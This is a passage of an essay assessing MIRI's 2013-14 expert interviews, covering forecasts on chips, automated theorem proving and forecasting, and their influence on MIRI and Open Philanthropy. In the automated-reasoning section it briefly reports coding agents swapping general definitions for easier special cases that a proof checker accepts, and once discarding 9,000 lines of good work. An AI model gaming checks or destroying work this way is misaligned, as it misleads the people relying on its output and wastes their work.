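These expectations applied only to general-purpose processors, and only if there was no breakthrough in manufacturing or chip design. AI developers mostly took the two routes he had recommended to avoid the problem. One was specialisation, for which he gave graphics processors (GPUs) as an example. The other was approximate computing, which accepts small errors in return for speed and lower power use. Nvidia's K40, a GPU introduced in late 2013, could do about 4.3 trillion 32-bit calculations a second. By Nvidia's specifications, its H100 of 2022 does nearly 1,000 trillion less precise, 16-bit calculations a second, using about three times as much power. Speed therefore rose about 230-fold in nine years, partly because neural networks can work at the lower precision.

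Developers have also connected far more chips, and by 2026 the largest technology companies were spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year, much of it on data centres. New chips are plainly still worth the investment. Esmaeilzadeh was right that adding cores would not be enough and that specialised hardware was promising, but a prediction of the computing power available for AI based on his 3.7 or 7.9 would have been much too low. His figure for dark silicon is harder to judge, because he said only that it "may" happen and because designers of modern chips can deliberately include specialised circuits that stay off until a program needs them.

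### Automated reasoning

Josef Urban made the most precise forecast of the three. He worked on programs that search for proofs in large libraries of computer-checked mathematics. These programs have to choose which of many thousands of earlier results to use, because irrelevant ones quickly overwhelm the search. Urban's systems learned from successful proofs which results to choose. Better choices led to more proofs, which became further training material. In *Josef Urban on Machine Learning and Automated Reasoning* (2013), Muehlhauser asked him what to expect over the next 20 years. Urban predicted that automated methods would be able to prove 80% of the lemmas in both Flyspeck, a formal proof of the Kepler conjecture about packing spheres, and the Mizar library, using the same versions of the libraries and the same computing resources. At the time of the interview, they could prove 47%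 of the lemmas in Flyspeck and 40% of those in Mizar.

Urban's forecast for Mizar is roughly on schedule. *MizAR 60 for Mizar 50* (Jakubův, Chvalovský and colleagues, 2023) reports automatic proofs of 58.4% of the theorems, up from 40.6% for the same version of the library and the same limit of 420 seconds of processor time per problem. Urban, a member of the team, had announced the result in 2021, when steady progress towards 80% would have given about 56%. By June 2024 the group had reached 80%, but only by counting every method it had tried and giving many of them the earlier results a human had chosen to start from. In an email that Rute (2024) quotes in *Percentage of Mizar theorems solved*, Urban distinguishes this result from his forecast, which he had turned into a bet due in 2034.

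The limit on computing made the forecast a fair test of better methods. But it also excludes the development that has mattered most, so theorems proved by an AI agent running for days in a data centre don't count towards Urban's bet.

His other expectation was less exact and has fared better. He thought it quite reachable within 20 years for computers to turn most mathematics textbooks into formal, checkable proofs. The obstacles had been too few texts paired with formal versions to learn from, too small a library of background knowledge, and provers too weak to fill in the steps that textbooks leave out. In 2014 he gave the goal a conservative 25 years. In late 2025 he tried it on James Munkres's *Topology* with general-purpose coding agents. *130k Lines of Formal Topology in Two Weeks* (Urban, 2026) describes a very simple setup in which an agent writes proofs, a checker reports errors,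 and a script prompts the agent to continue. The two weeks cost about $100 in subscription fees, although one tool estimated that the same use would have cost thousands of dollars without a subscription.

Urban and three colleagues then repeated the exercise in Isabelle, a more mature proof system. The agents outlined each proof with the steps left blank, then used Isabelle's automated provers to fill them in. *Munkres' General Topology Autoformalized in Isabelle/HOL* (Bryant, Huerta y Munive and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agents covered all 39 sections on general topology, except the exercises, in 24 active days. They proved 806 results, and no human wrote any of the code.

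The comparison suggests that Urban had overestimated one of his obstacles. Automated provers helped little in the first experiment, but the agents managed by writing the detailed steps themselves. Better tools mainly shortened the work. One theorem that took 10,369 lines in the first system took 324 in Isabelle, or about 3,600 with the supporting results in its section. The agents still needed some supervision. Urban found them replacing general definitions with easier special cases, which a checker will accept, and they once threw away 9,000 lines of good work.

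Others have since gone well beyond such textbooks. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) announces a computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, whose original proof fills about 15,000 pages. Its staff directed dozens of agents for 24 days. Nine days later the company released a formal version of a roughly 7,500-page reference work on algebraic geometry, which it describes in *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean*. In 2013 Urban had told Muehlhauser that formal libraries were still quite far from covering PhD-level mathematics, and that AI predictions usually come true but often take longer than expected. Most textbooks have still not been formalised, but the ability to formalise them came much earlier than he predicted.

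### Forecasting tournaments

Lyle Ungar, a computer scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, belonged to a team that had won a US government forecasting tournament two years running. In *Lyle Ungar on forecasting*, published on 26 March 2014, Muehlhauser asked what had made its members accurate. The team gave volunteers about 45 minutes of training, let them work in groups and put the top 2% into elite teams. The training covered habits such as starting from how often similar events have happened and averaging several estimates, and Ungar was surprised by how much it helped. He thought that weekly practice with prompt, exact feedback mattered more than further lessons, and that the best forecasters were hard-working collectors of information rather than specialists.

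He chose forecasting methods by how much relevant history there was. A statistical model suits a city's energy use on a given day, because the important factors are known and there are thousands of earlier days to learn from. For events like coups in Mali, he recommended prediction markets or teams of people, because there have been too few coups to model and it is not obvious which other countries are similar. He placed economic forecasts somewhere in between.

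Ungar made no dated forecast to check, but his division of labour between people and computers is less clear-cut now. His reasoning about small samples was sound for models fitted to past cases of one kind of event, but a language model can read the news and weigh conflicting reports, which is much closer to what his volunteers did.

The tournament covered events between a week and a year away, so it left open the question that mattered most to MIRI, which was how well people can forecast further ahead. When Muehlhauser asked about two to five years, the interviewee said that his best forecasters were "super, but not magic" and would be less accurate, and that few funders would wait five years to find out. His team was instead trying clusters of questions, in which short-term questions with clear answers stand in for a distant or vague one. Changes in the short-term forecasts then shift the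 estimate for the long-term outcome. This works only if the short-term questions are correlated with the distant outcome, and for something that has never happened, such as the arrival of AGI, there are no past cases to check that against.

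## What did the interviews change at MIRI and Open Philanthropy?

Muehlhauser first assessed the sixteen interviews of 2013 in February 2014, in MIRI's review of its strategic research. He wrote that work meant to test the institute's assumptions had either weakly confirmed them or taken small steps towards a proper test. Work meant to supply new facts had typically led to small changes of view, and he gave as examples what he had learned from Esmaeilzadeh about the future of computer chips and from Urban about automated mathematics. He also wrote that many of the interviews had built relationships with helpful experts.

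Muehlhauser had not expected more, because he had guessed that a single 2:1 update might take as much work as ten PhD theses. Such an update doubles the odds, so it would raise someone's confidence in a claim from 20% (odds of 1:4) to only 33% (2:4). A few hours of correspondence with an expert could hardly do more. When he reviewed MIRI's research for 2013 and 2014, he did not name any decision that an interview had changed.

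### Agreement as evidence

One of the weak confirmations came from Morrisett, who told Muehlhauser that he completely agreed with a MIRI blog post about mathematical proofs and security. The strength of that evidence depends on how likely Morrisett would have been to agree if the post had been wrong. Suppose nine in ten guests like him would agree with a correct post, and eight in ten would agree with a mistaken one. One guest's agreement would then raise the probability that the post is correct from 20% to only about 22%. Six guests would have to agree independently to roughly double the odds that it is correct.

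Nobody knows the real proportions, but MIRI's choice of guests probably made them similar. Morrisett's project, SAFE, relied on the same assumption MIRI wanted to test. MIRI also interviewed people known for disagreeing with it, but not always about the disagreement. Karnofsky's interview, for example, did not cover his critique of MIRI.

Muehlhauser's wording could make agreement easier still. In *Holden Karnofsky on Transparent Research Analyses*, Muehlhauser (2013) listed six things GiveWell did to help readers judge its work, such as publishing notes of its conversations with experts, and asked whether Karnofsky agreed with this interpretation. Karnofsky did. Muehlhauser then quoted the economist Robin Hanson's view that people with unusual opinions need strong outside indicators that they are likely to be right, and again invited a yes by asking whether Karnofsky agreed. Karnofsky did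 not fully agree, because he thought a strong enough argument could make up for weak outside indicators. Guests with a settled view could evidently resist a leading question, but a yes to one is weaker evidence than the same opinion offered unprompted.

MIRI's meeting with its critics on 27 October 2013 was a harder test. Karnofsky came with Jacob Steinhardt, then a graduate student in computer science at Stanford, and Dario Amodei, then a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics there, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic. In Open Philanthropy's transcript, Karnofsky says the three often complained to one another about MIRI's strategy without really knowing what MIRI was doing or why. MIRI's summary (2014) lists twelve disagreements.

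Steinhardt, Amodei and Yudkowsky discussed the assumption that safety has to be built into an AI from the start. Steinhardt thought that the more technical work was done on safety, the later developers could add it. Amodei asked about a vision system, of the kind Google might build within 10 or 20 years, that would work well although nobody understood how it worked internally. He doubted that an AI containing such a part would necessarily be dangerous. Yudkowsky was basically happy to include the part if a well-understood algorithm had learned it from data and it only described the world. He was much more worried about parts that choose actions, especially changes to the AI's own code, where one error could permanently alter its goals. He thought developers could reuse pieces of an existing AI in a safe design, but probably could not add a safe design to a finished system.

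Steinhardt also thought that logical methods were unlikely to scale to human-level AI and that statistical ones could be very robust. He seems to have been right about logic, since neural networks now lead the field, but their robustness is still disputed. He and Amodei considered an AI that simply answers questions relatively plausible, while Yudkowsky thought it would be really hard to build. Today's language models are closer to what the two critics expected. But they also expected that examining such a system's internal state would not be too hard. Yudkowsky replied that programs are often opaque at first and become only partly transparent later, which describes neural networks well.

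MIRI got weak confirmation from sixteen interviews and a dozen specific objections from one long conversation with critics. The critics were better placed to find faults because they had come to discuss MIRI's plans and could respond immediately. Muehlhauser drew a similar lesson in his review, where he proposed talking to intelligent critics who represented the groups MIRI wanted to influence, such as AI researchers and very large donors, writing about their concerns, and then returning to see which objections remained.

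### Who read them

The only figures for the interviews' audience are web traffic counts. By February 2014, the interviews with Aaronson and Esmaeilzadeh had about 13,500 unique page views each. Among MIRI's strategic and expository writing from 2013, only Muehlhauser's article on when AI would arrive had more, with about 15,500. None of that year's other 14 interviews is on his list of the most-viewed pages, which goes down to about 3,500 views, so a typical interview had a much smaller audience. Older pages had more time to collect views, and the counts don't show what readers did with what they read. Muehlhauser suggested surveying the people MIRI hoped to influence, but he reported no such survey when he reviewed 2014 a year later.

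Even people close to MIRI could miss the interviews. Around the start of September 2013, Muehlhauser discussed MIRI's strategy in the comments on Wei Dai's LessWrong post *How can we ensure that a Friendly AI team will be sane enough?* Dai had attended MIRI's decision theory workshop in 2010, and MIRI's *2013 in Review* credits him and a few other researchers outside the institute with much of the later progress in that area. Dai complained that MIRI was making almost no effort to interest people in strategy, and argued that more public work on strategy would be safer than drawing people into technical work that might also speed up AGI.

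Muehlhauser objected that he interviewed experts, mostly about strategic issues, and wrote strategic analyses for MIRI's blog. Dai admitted that he had missed this work because he followed LessWrong more closely than the blog, and asked why Muehlhauser did not post it in both places. Muehlhauser said he had tried that once and got little response. Dai replied that the post had drawn 11 comments on LessWrong and none on MIRI's blog. Muehlhauser was partly trying to start a discussion on the blog.

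MIRI had published only about half a dozen interviews by then, so they were easier to miss than they would be a year later. But Dai was the kind of reader most likely to use them, and MIRI was publishing them where such readers might not look.

### Why MIRI stopped

Muehlhauser lowered the interviews' priority in mid-2014, citing "apparent diminishing returns". He did not explain how he had judged the returns. Later guests may have taught him less than earlier ones, or MIRI may already have interviewed the people it most wanted to hear from.

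MIRI also had reasons to stop that were unrelated to how useful the interviews were. The top three goals in its mid-2014 plan were to produce more technical research, recruit technical researchers and raise money. At the October meeting, Muehlhauser had said he preferred technical work because he thought it attracted stronger thinkers than strategy did and was easier to get academics interested in, and because other groups had taken over some of MIRI's former work. He also expected some strategic insights to come only from trying to design a safe AI. One example was how much extra work it would take to get from an AGI to a friendly one without ending up with something worse than an indifferent machine. In the exchange with Dai, he had acknowledged that the technical work had so far produced very little strategic information, since MIRI had not been doing it for long.

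These reasons would have favoured cutting the interviews even if every new one had been as useful as the first, so the decision is weak evidence that they had stopped being worthwhile. By the time Muehlhauser reviewed 2014, MIRI had four full-time technical researchers, up from one. It was still willing to support strategic research, but only if donors funded it specifically and it needed little management.

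### Researchers and technical work

Two guests later worked with MIRI, but MIRI had met both of them before interviewing them. Benja Fallenstein's 2013 interview was about the Löbian obstacle, a problem for an AI that rewrites itself. Suppose the AI will switch to a new version only if it can prove that everything the new version does will be safe. The new version acts only when it has proved an action safe, so the old version must prove that whatever the new one proves is true. Löb's theorem prevents this if both use the same proof system, because a consistent system of the usual kind cannot prove in general that whatever it proves is true. The AI can then approve only successors that use weaker systems, so the proof system must get weaker with each generation.

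Fallenstein had already been working on this with MIRI. In April 2013 MIRI held a three-week workshop with 12 participants, and Fallenstein's approach to the obstacle was one of the three lines of work that progressed most. MIRI used its workshops partly to find people to hire, and Fallenstein joined the staff a year later. MIRI also recruited Nate Soares through a workshop, for which he had prepared with textbooks from MIRI's list of recommended courses. He joined in the same month as Fallenstein and later succeeded Muehlhauser.

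Nik Weaver, a mathematician, was interviewed in 2014 and was a visiting researcher at MIRI that year. He too had earlier contact with the institute, having visited one of the 2013 workshops on its first day. The interview therefore didn't start the relationship, though it may have strengthened it.

The interviews could have helped bring more experienced researchers to the workshops, as Muehlhauser wanted. Only three of the 35 researchers who took part in 2013 were assistant professors or more senior. The interviews put him in touch with many experienced people, but he wrote in early 2014 that experienced professors were "not yet knocking down our door" to ask what they could study. It was too early to judge whether the interviews had worked, since he expected effects on other researchers to take several years.

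The interviews may have contributed more by showing MIRI how its problems connected with established research. Muehlhauser had found earlier academic work related to every open problem Yudkowsky had described. He concluded that researchers could present much Friendly AI research as ordinary work in logic, computer science or economics. He also interviewed three of the people whose papers he listed. Bas Steunebrink had worked on programs that improve themselves, Laurent Orseau on agents that are part of the world they learn about, and Milind Tambe on how much independence an artificial agent should have from its human supervisors.

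However, Muehlhauser listed their papers, not what they had told him. He usually prepared for an interview by reading the guest's work, so he may have found the guests through their papers. It is just as hard to trace the interviews' influence on MIRI's 2014 posts about AGI safety engineering and trends in information technology, because MIRI had other material on both subjects, including Yampolskiy and Joshua Fox's paper on safety engineering and Grace's study of progress in algorithms.

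Another meeting with a critic is the clearest case of a conversation contributing to a lesson Muehlhauser stated. On 21 January 2014, according to MIRI (2014), he met Steinhardt to discuss subjects including research directions and how MIRI communicated its research. In his review of 2013, Muehlhauser used their conversation as an example of a common complaint from leading researchers, that MIRI's work was not formal enough or took too much effort to understand. Even in this case, he wrote that he had long thought so and that the year's experience had only reinforced his view.

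### GiveWell's own conversations

Open Philanthropy began as GiveWell Labs, which investigated causes that are harder to evaluate than global health. In his interview, Karnofsky told Muehlhauser that GiveWell was learning more from conversations in this programme than in its earlier work, so it was publishing many more conversation notes. Writing up its thinking took perhaps half of GiveWell's research time. He would have wanted to spend almost as much time on it even if no outsider could read the results, because writing often exposed problems that the researchers had forgotten and made them rethink their conclusions.

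Muehlhauser told him that GiveWell was a helpful model for research on things that are hard to measure, so it is hard to credit MIRI with introducing published interviews at Open Philanthropy. The edited record of a phone call between Karnofsky and Jaan Tallinn (2011) shows that GiveWell had used a similar method before the series started. Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, was a MIRI donor, and the call was about the institute's research. In February 2014 GiveWell also spoke to Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher at Berkeley, with Steinhardt taking part. *A conversation with Stuart Russell on February 28, 2014* (2014) is a GiveWell staff summary of Russell's main points, whereas MIRI usually published a guest's own written answers. Timelines Wiki dates MIRI's first interview series to 2007, so MIRI did not need GiveWell's example either.

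Muehlhauser (2014), in *Conversation with Holden Karnofsky about Future-Oriented Philanthropy*, lists the interview as one of five conversations with Karnofsky that MIRI had published by February 2014. The most revealing of the five took place on 16 January 2014. According to Karnofsky's summary in MIRI's *Existential Risk Strategy Conversation with Holden Karnofsky* (2014), he took "existential risk" to mean events that would wipe out humanity more or less immediately. Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky also meant anything that would leave humanity far short of its potential, such as never settling space. It took them about nine pages of transcript to clear up this misunderstanding.

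Karnofsky thought people had a bad record of predicting where civilisation was heading but a good record of improving it by doing good things. Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky agreed that ordinary good works had a good record, but they worried that faster economic growth would speed up research on AI's abilities more than research on its safety, because research on abilities is easier to divide among many people and funders. They were much less sure of this than of their other views about AI.

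Karnofsky was already open to funding work on existential risk. He thought it looked neglected, but wanted to examine other causes before deciding how neglected it was. In January 2014, Yudkowsky asked him how much money he would need to control before trying to do something about such risks. Karnofsky said it was less than the amount held by Good Ventures, the foundation that worked with GiveWell. Open Philanthropy later became a large funder of AI safety research, but Karnofsky based his answer on his own view of where money was short, and did not attribute it to anything an expert had told Muehlhauser.

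GiveWell did link to one 2013 MIRI blog post to explain its own research strategy, but the post was an analysis, not an interview. In it, Muehlhauser briefly discussed combining several models of a problem.

Muehlhauser's move from MIRI to Open Philanthropy in 2015 is the most direct connection between them. By then Karnofsky had seen him prepare questions, argue about strategy and publish the results, so the conversations plausibly helped him get the job. There were also other reasons to hire him, as Timelines Wiki reports that people credited him with making MIRI more professional and improving its relations with donors and the effective altruism movement.

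### Muehlhauser's later reports

Muehlhauser's first large report with a close parallel in the interviews was about how new fields grow. In July 2014 he had interviewed the sociologist Scott Frickel, who with Neil Gross had proposed a general theory of scientific and intellectual movements. Muehlhauser summarises the theory's four propositions in *Scott Frickel on intellectual movements*. A movement is more likely to emerge when high-status thinkers are unhappy with the main tendencies of their time. It is more likely to succeed if it has resources such as money and jobs, if it has places where members can spend time with possible recruits, and if it presents its ideas in terms that matter to people already in the field.

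MIRI was trying to start a field, although neither man mentioned AI in the interview. Muehlhauser asked who could use such research. Frickel suggested academics who wanted to change the direction of their own field, and said that many scientists wrongly believed the best new ideas win by themselves. He thought ideas win when their supporters build networks and alliances, but he described the theory as still under development. MIRI had also started doing much of what the theory recommends before the interview. Its workshops brought possible recruits together for a week or more, and Muehlhauser had already argued for presenting its problems in the language of established disciplines.

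In *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth*, Muehlhauser (2017) looks at similar questions from a funder's perspective. He wrote it as part of Open Philanthropy's existing research on the history of philanthropy, and looked for cases in that research, *The Almanac of American Philanthropy* and other sources. The cases include bioethics, cryonics, the conservative legal movement and the study of ageing in American medicine. He found that people had already tried most of the obvious ways to build a field, such as paying for workshops, fellowships, professorships and research centres, and that these often work.

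This fits Frickel's proposition about resources, but one could easily reach the same conclusion from the history of philanthropy alone. Frickel had also warned that case studies provide rich detail about single movements but reveal relatively little about the wider conditions in which movements succeed, so he wanted systematic comparisons. His warning applies to the report, because Muehlhauser's cases, which he studied in varying depth, show that the usual methods can work but not how often they fail.

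Muehlhauser also published a report in 2017 on consciousness and moral patienthood, the question of which beings matter morally for their own sake. The most closely related interview in the series is with Suzana Herculano-Houzel, a neuroscientist known for counting neurons in the brains of different species. Her counts had appeared in scientific journals, so anyone comparing animal minds could use them without the interview.

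Muehlhauser was already asking in 2013 how well people could plan decades ahead. In January 2014 he suggested to Karnofsky that they disagreed about how much anyone could work out about the future, and Karnofsky called this their main disagreement. By September 2016 Muehlhauser was at Open Philanthropy, studying the track record of long-range forecasts. He wrote in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (2016) that he was doing this to inform the organisation's thinking about long-term investment and "hits-based giving", which means accepting many failed grants for the sake of a few great successes.

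In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) reports that it was difficult to learn much from past forecasts of events ten or more years ahead. Many were too vague to score, and even when a forecast was precise, it could be hard to find out what had happened. Very few studies could show which methods had made forecasters more accurate. Open Philanthropy planned to keep making numerical long-range forecasts about its own work so that it could eventually check them.
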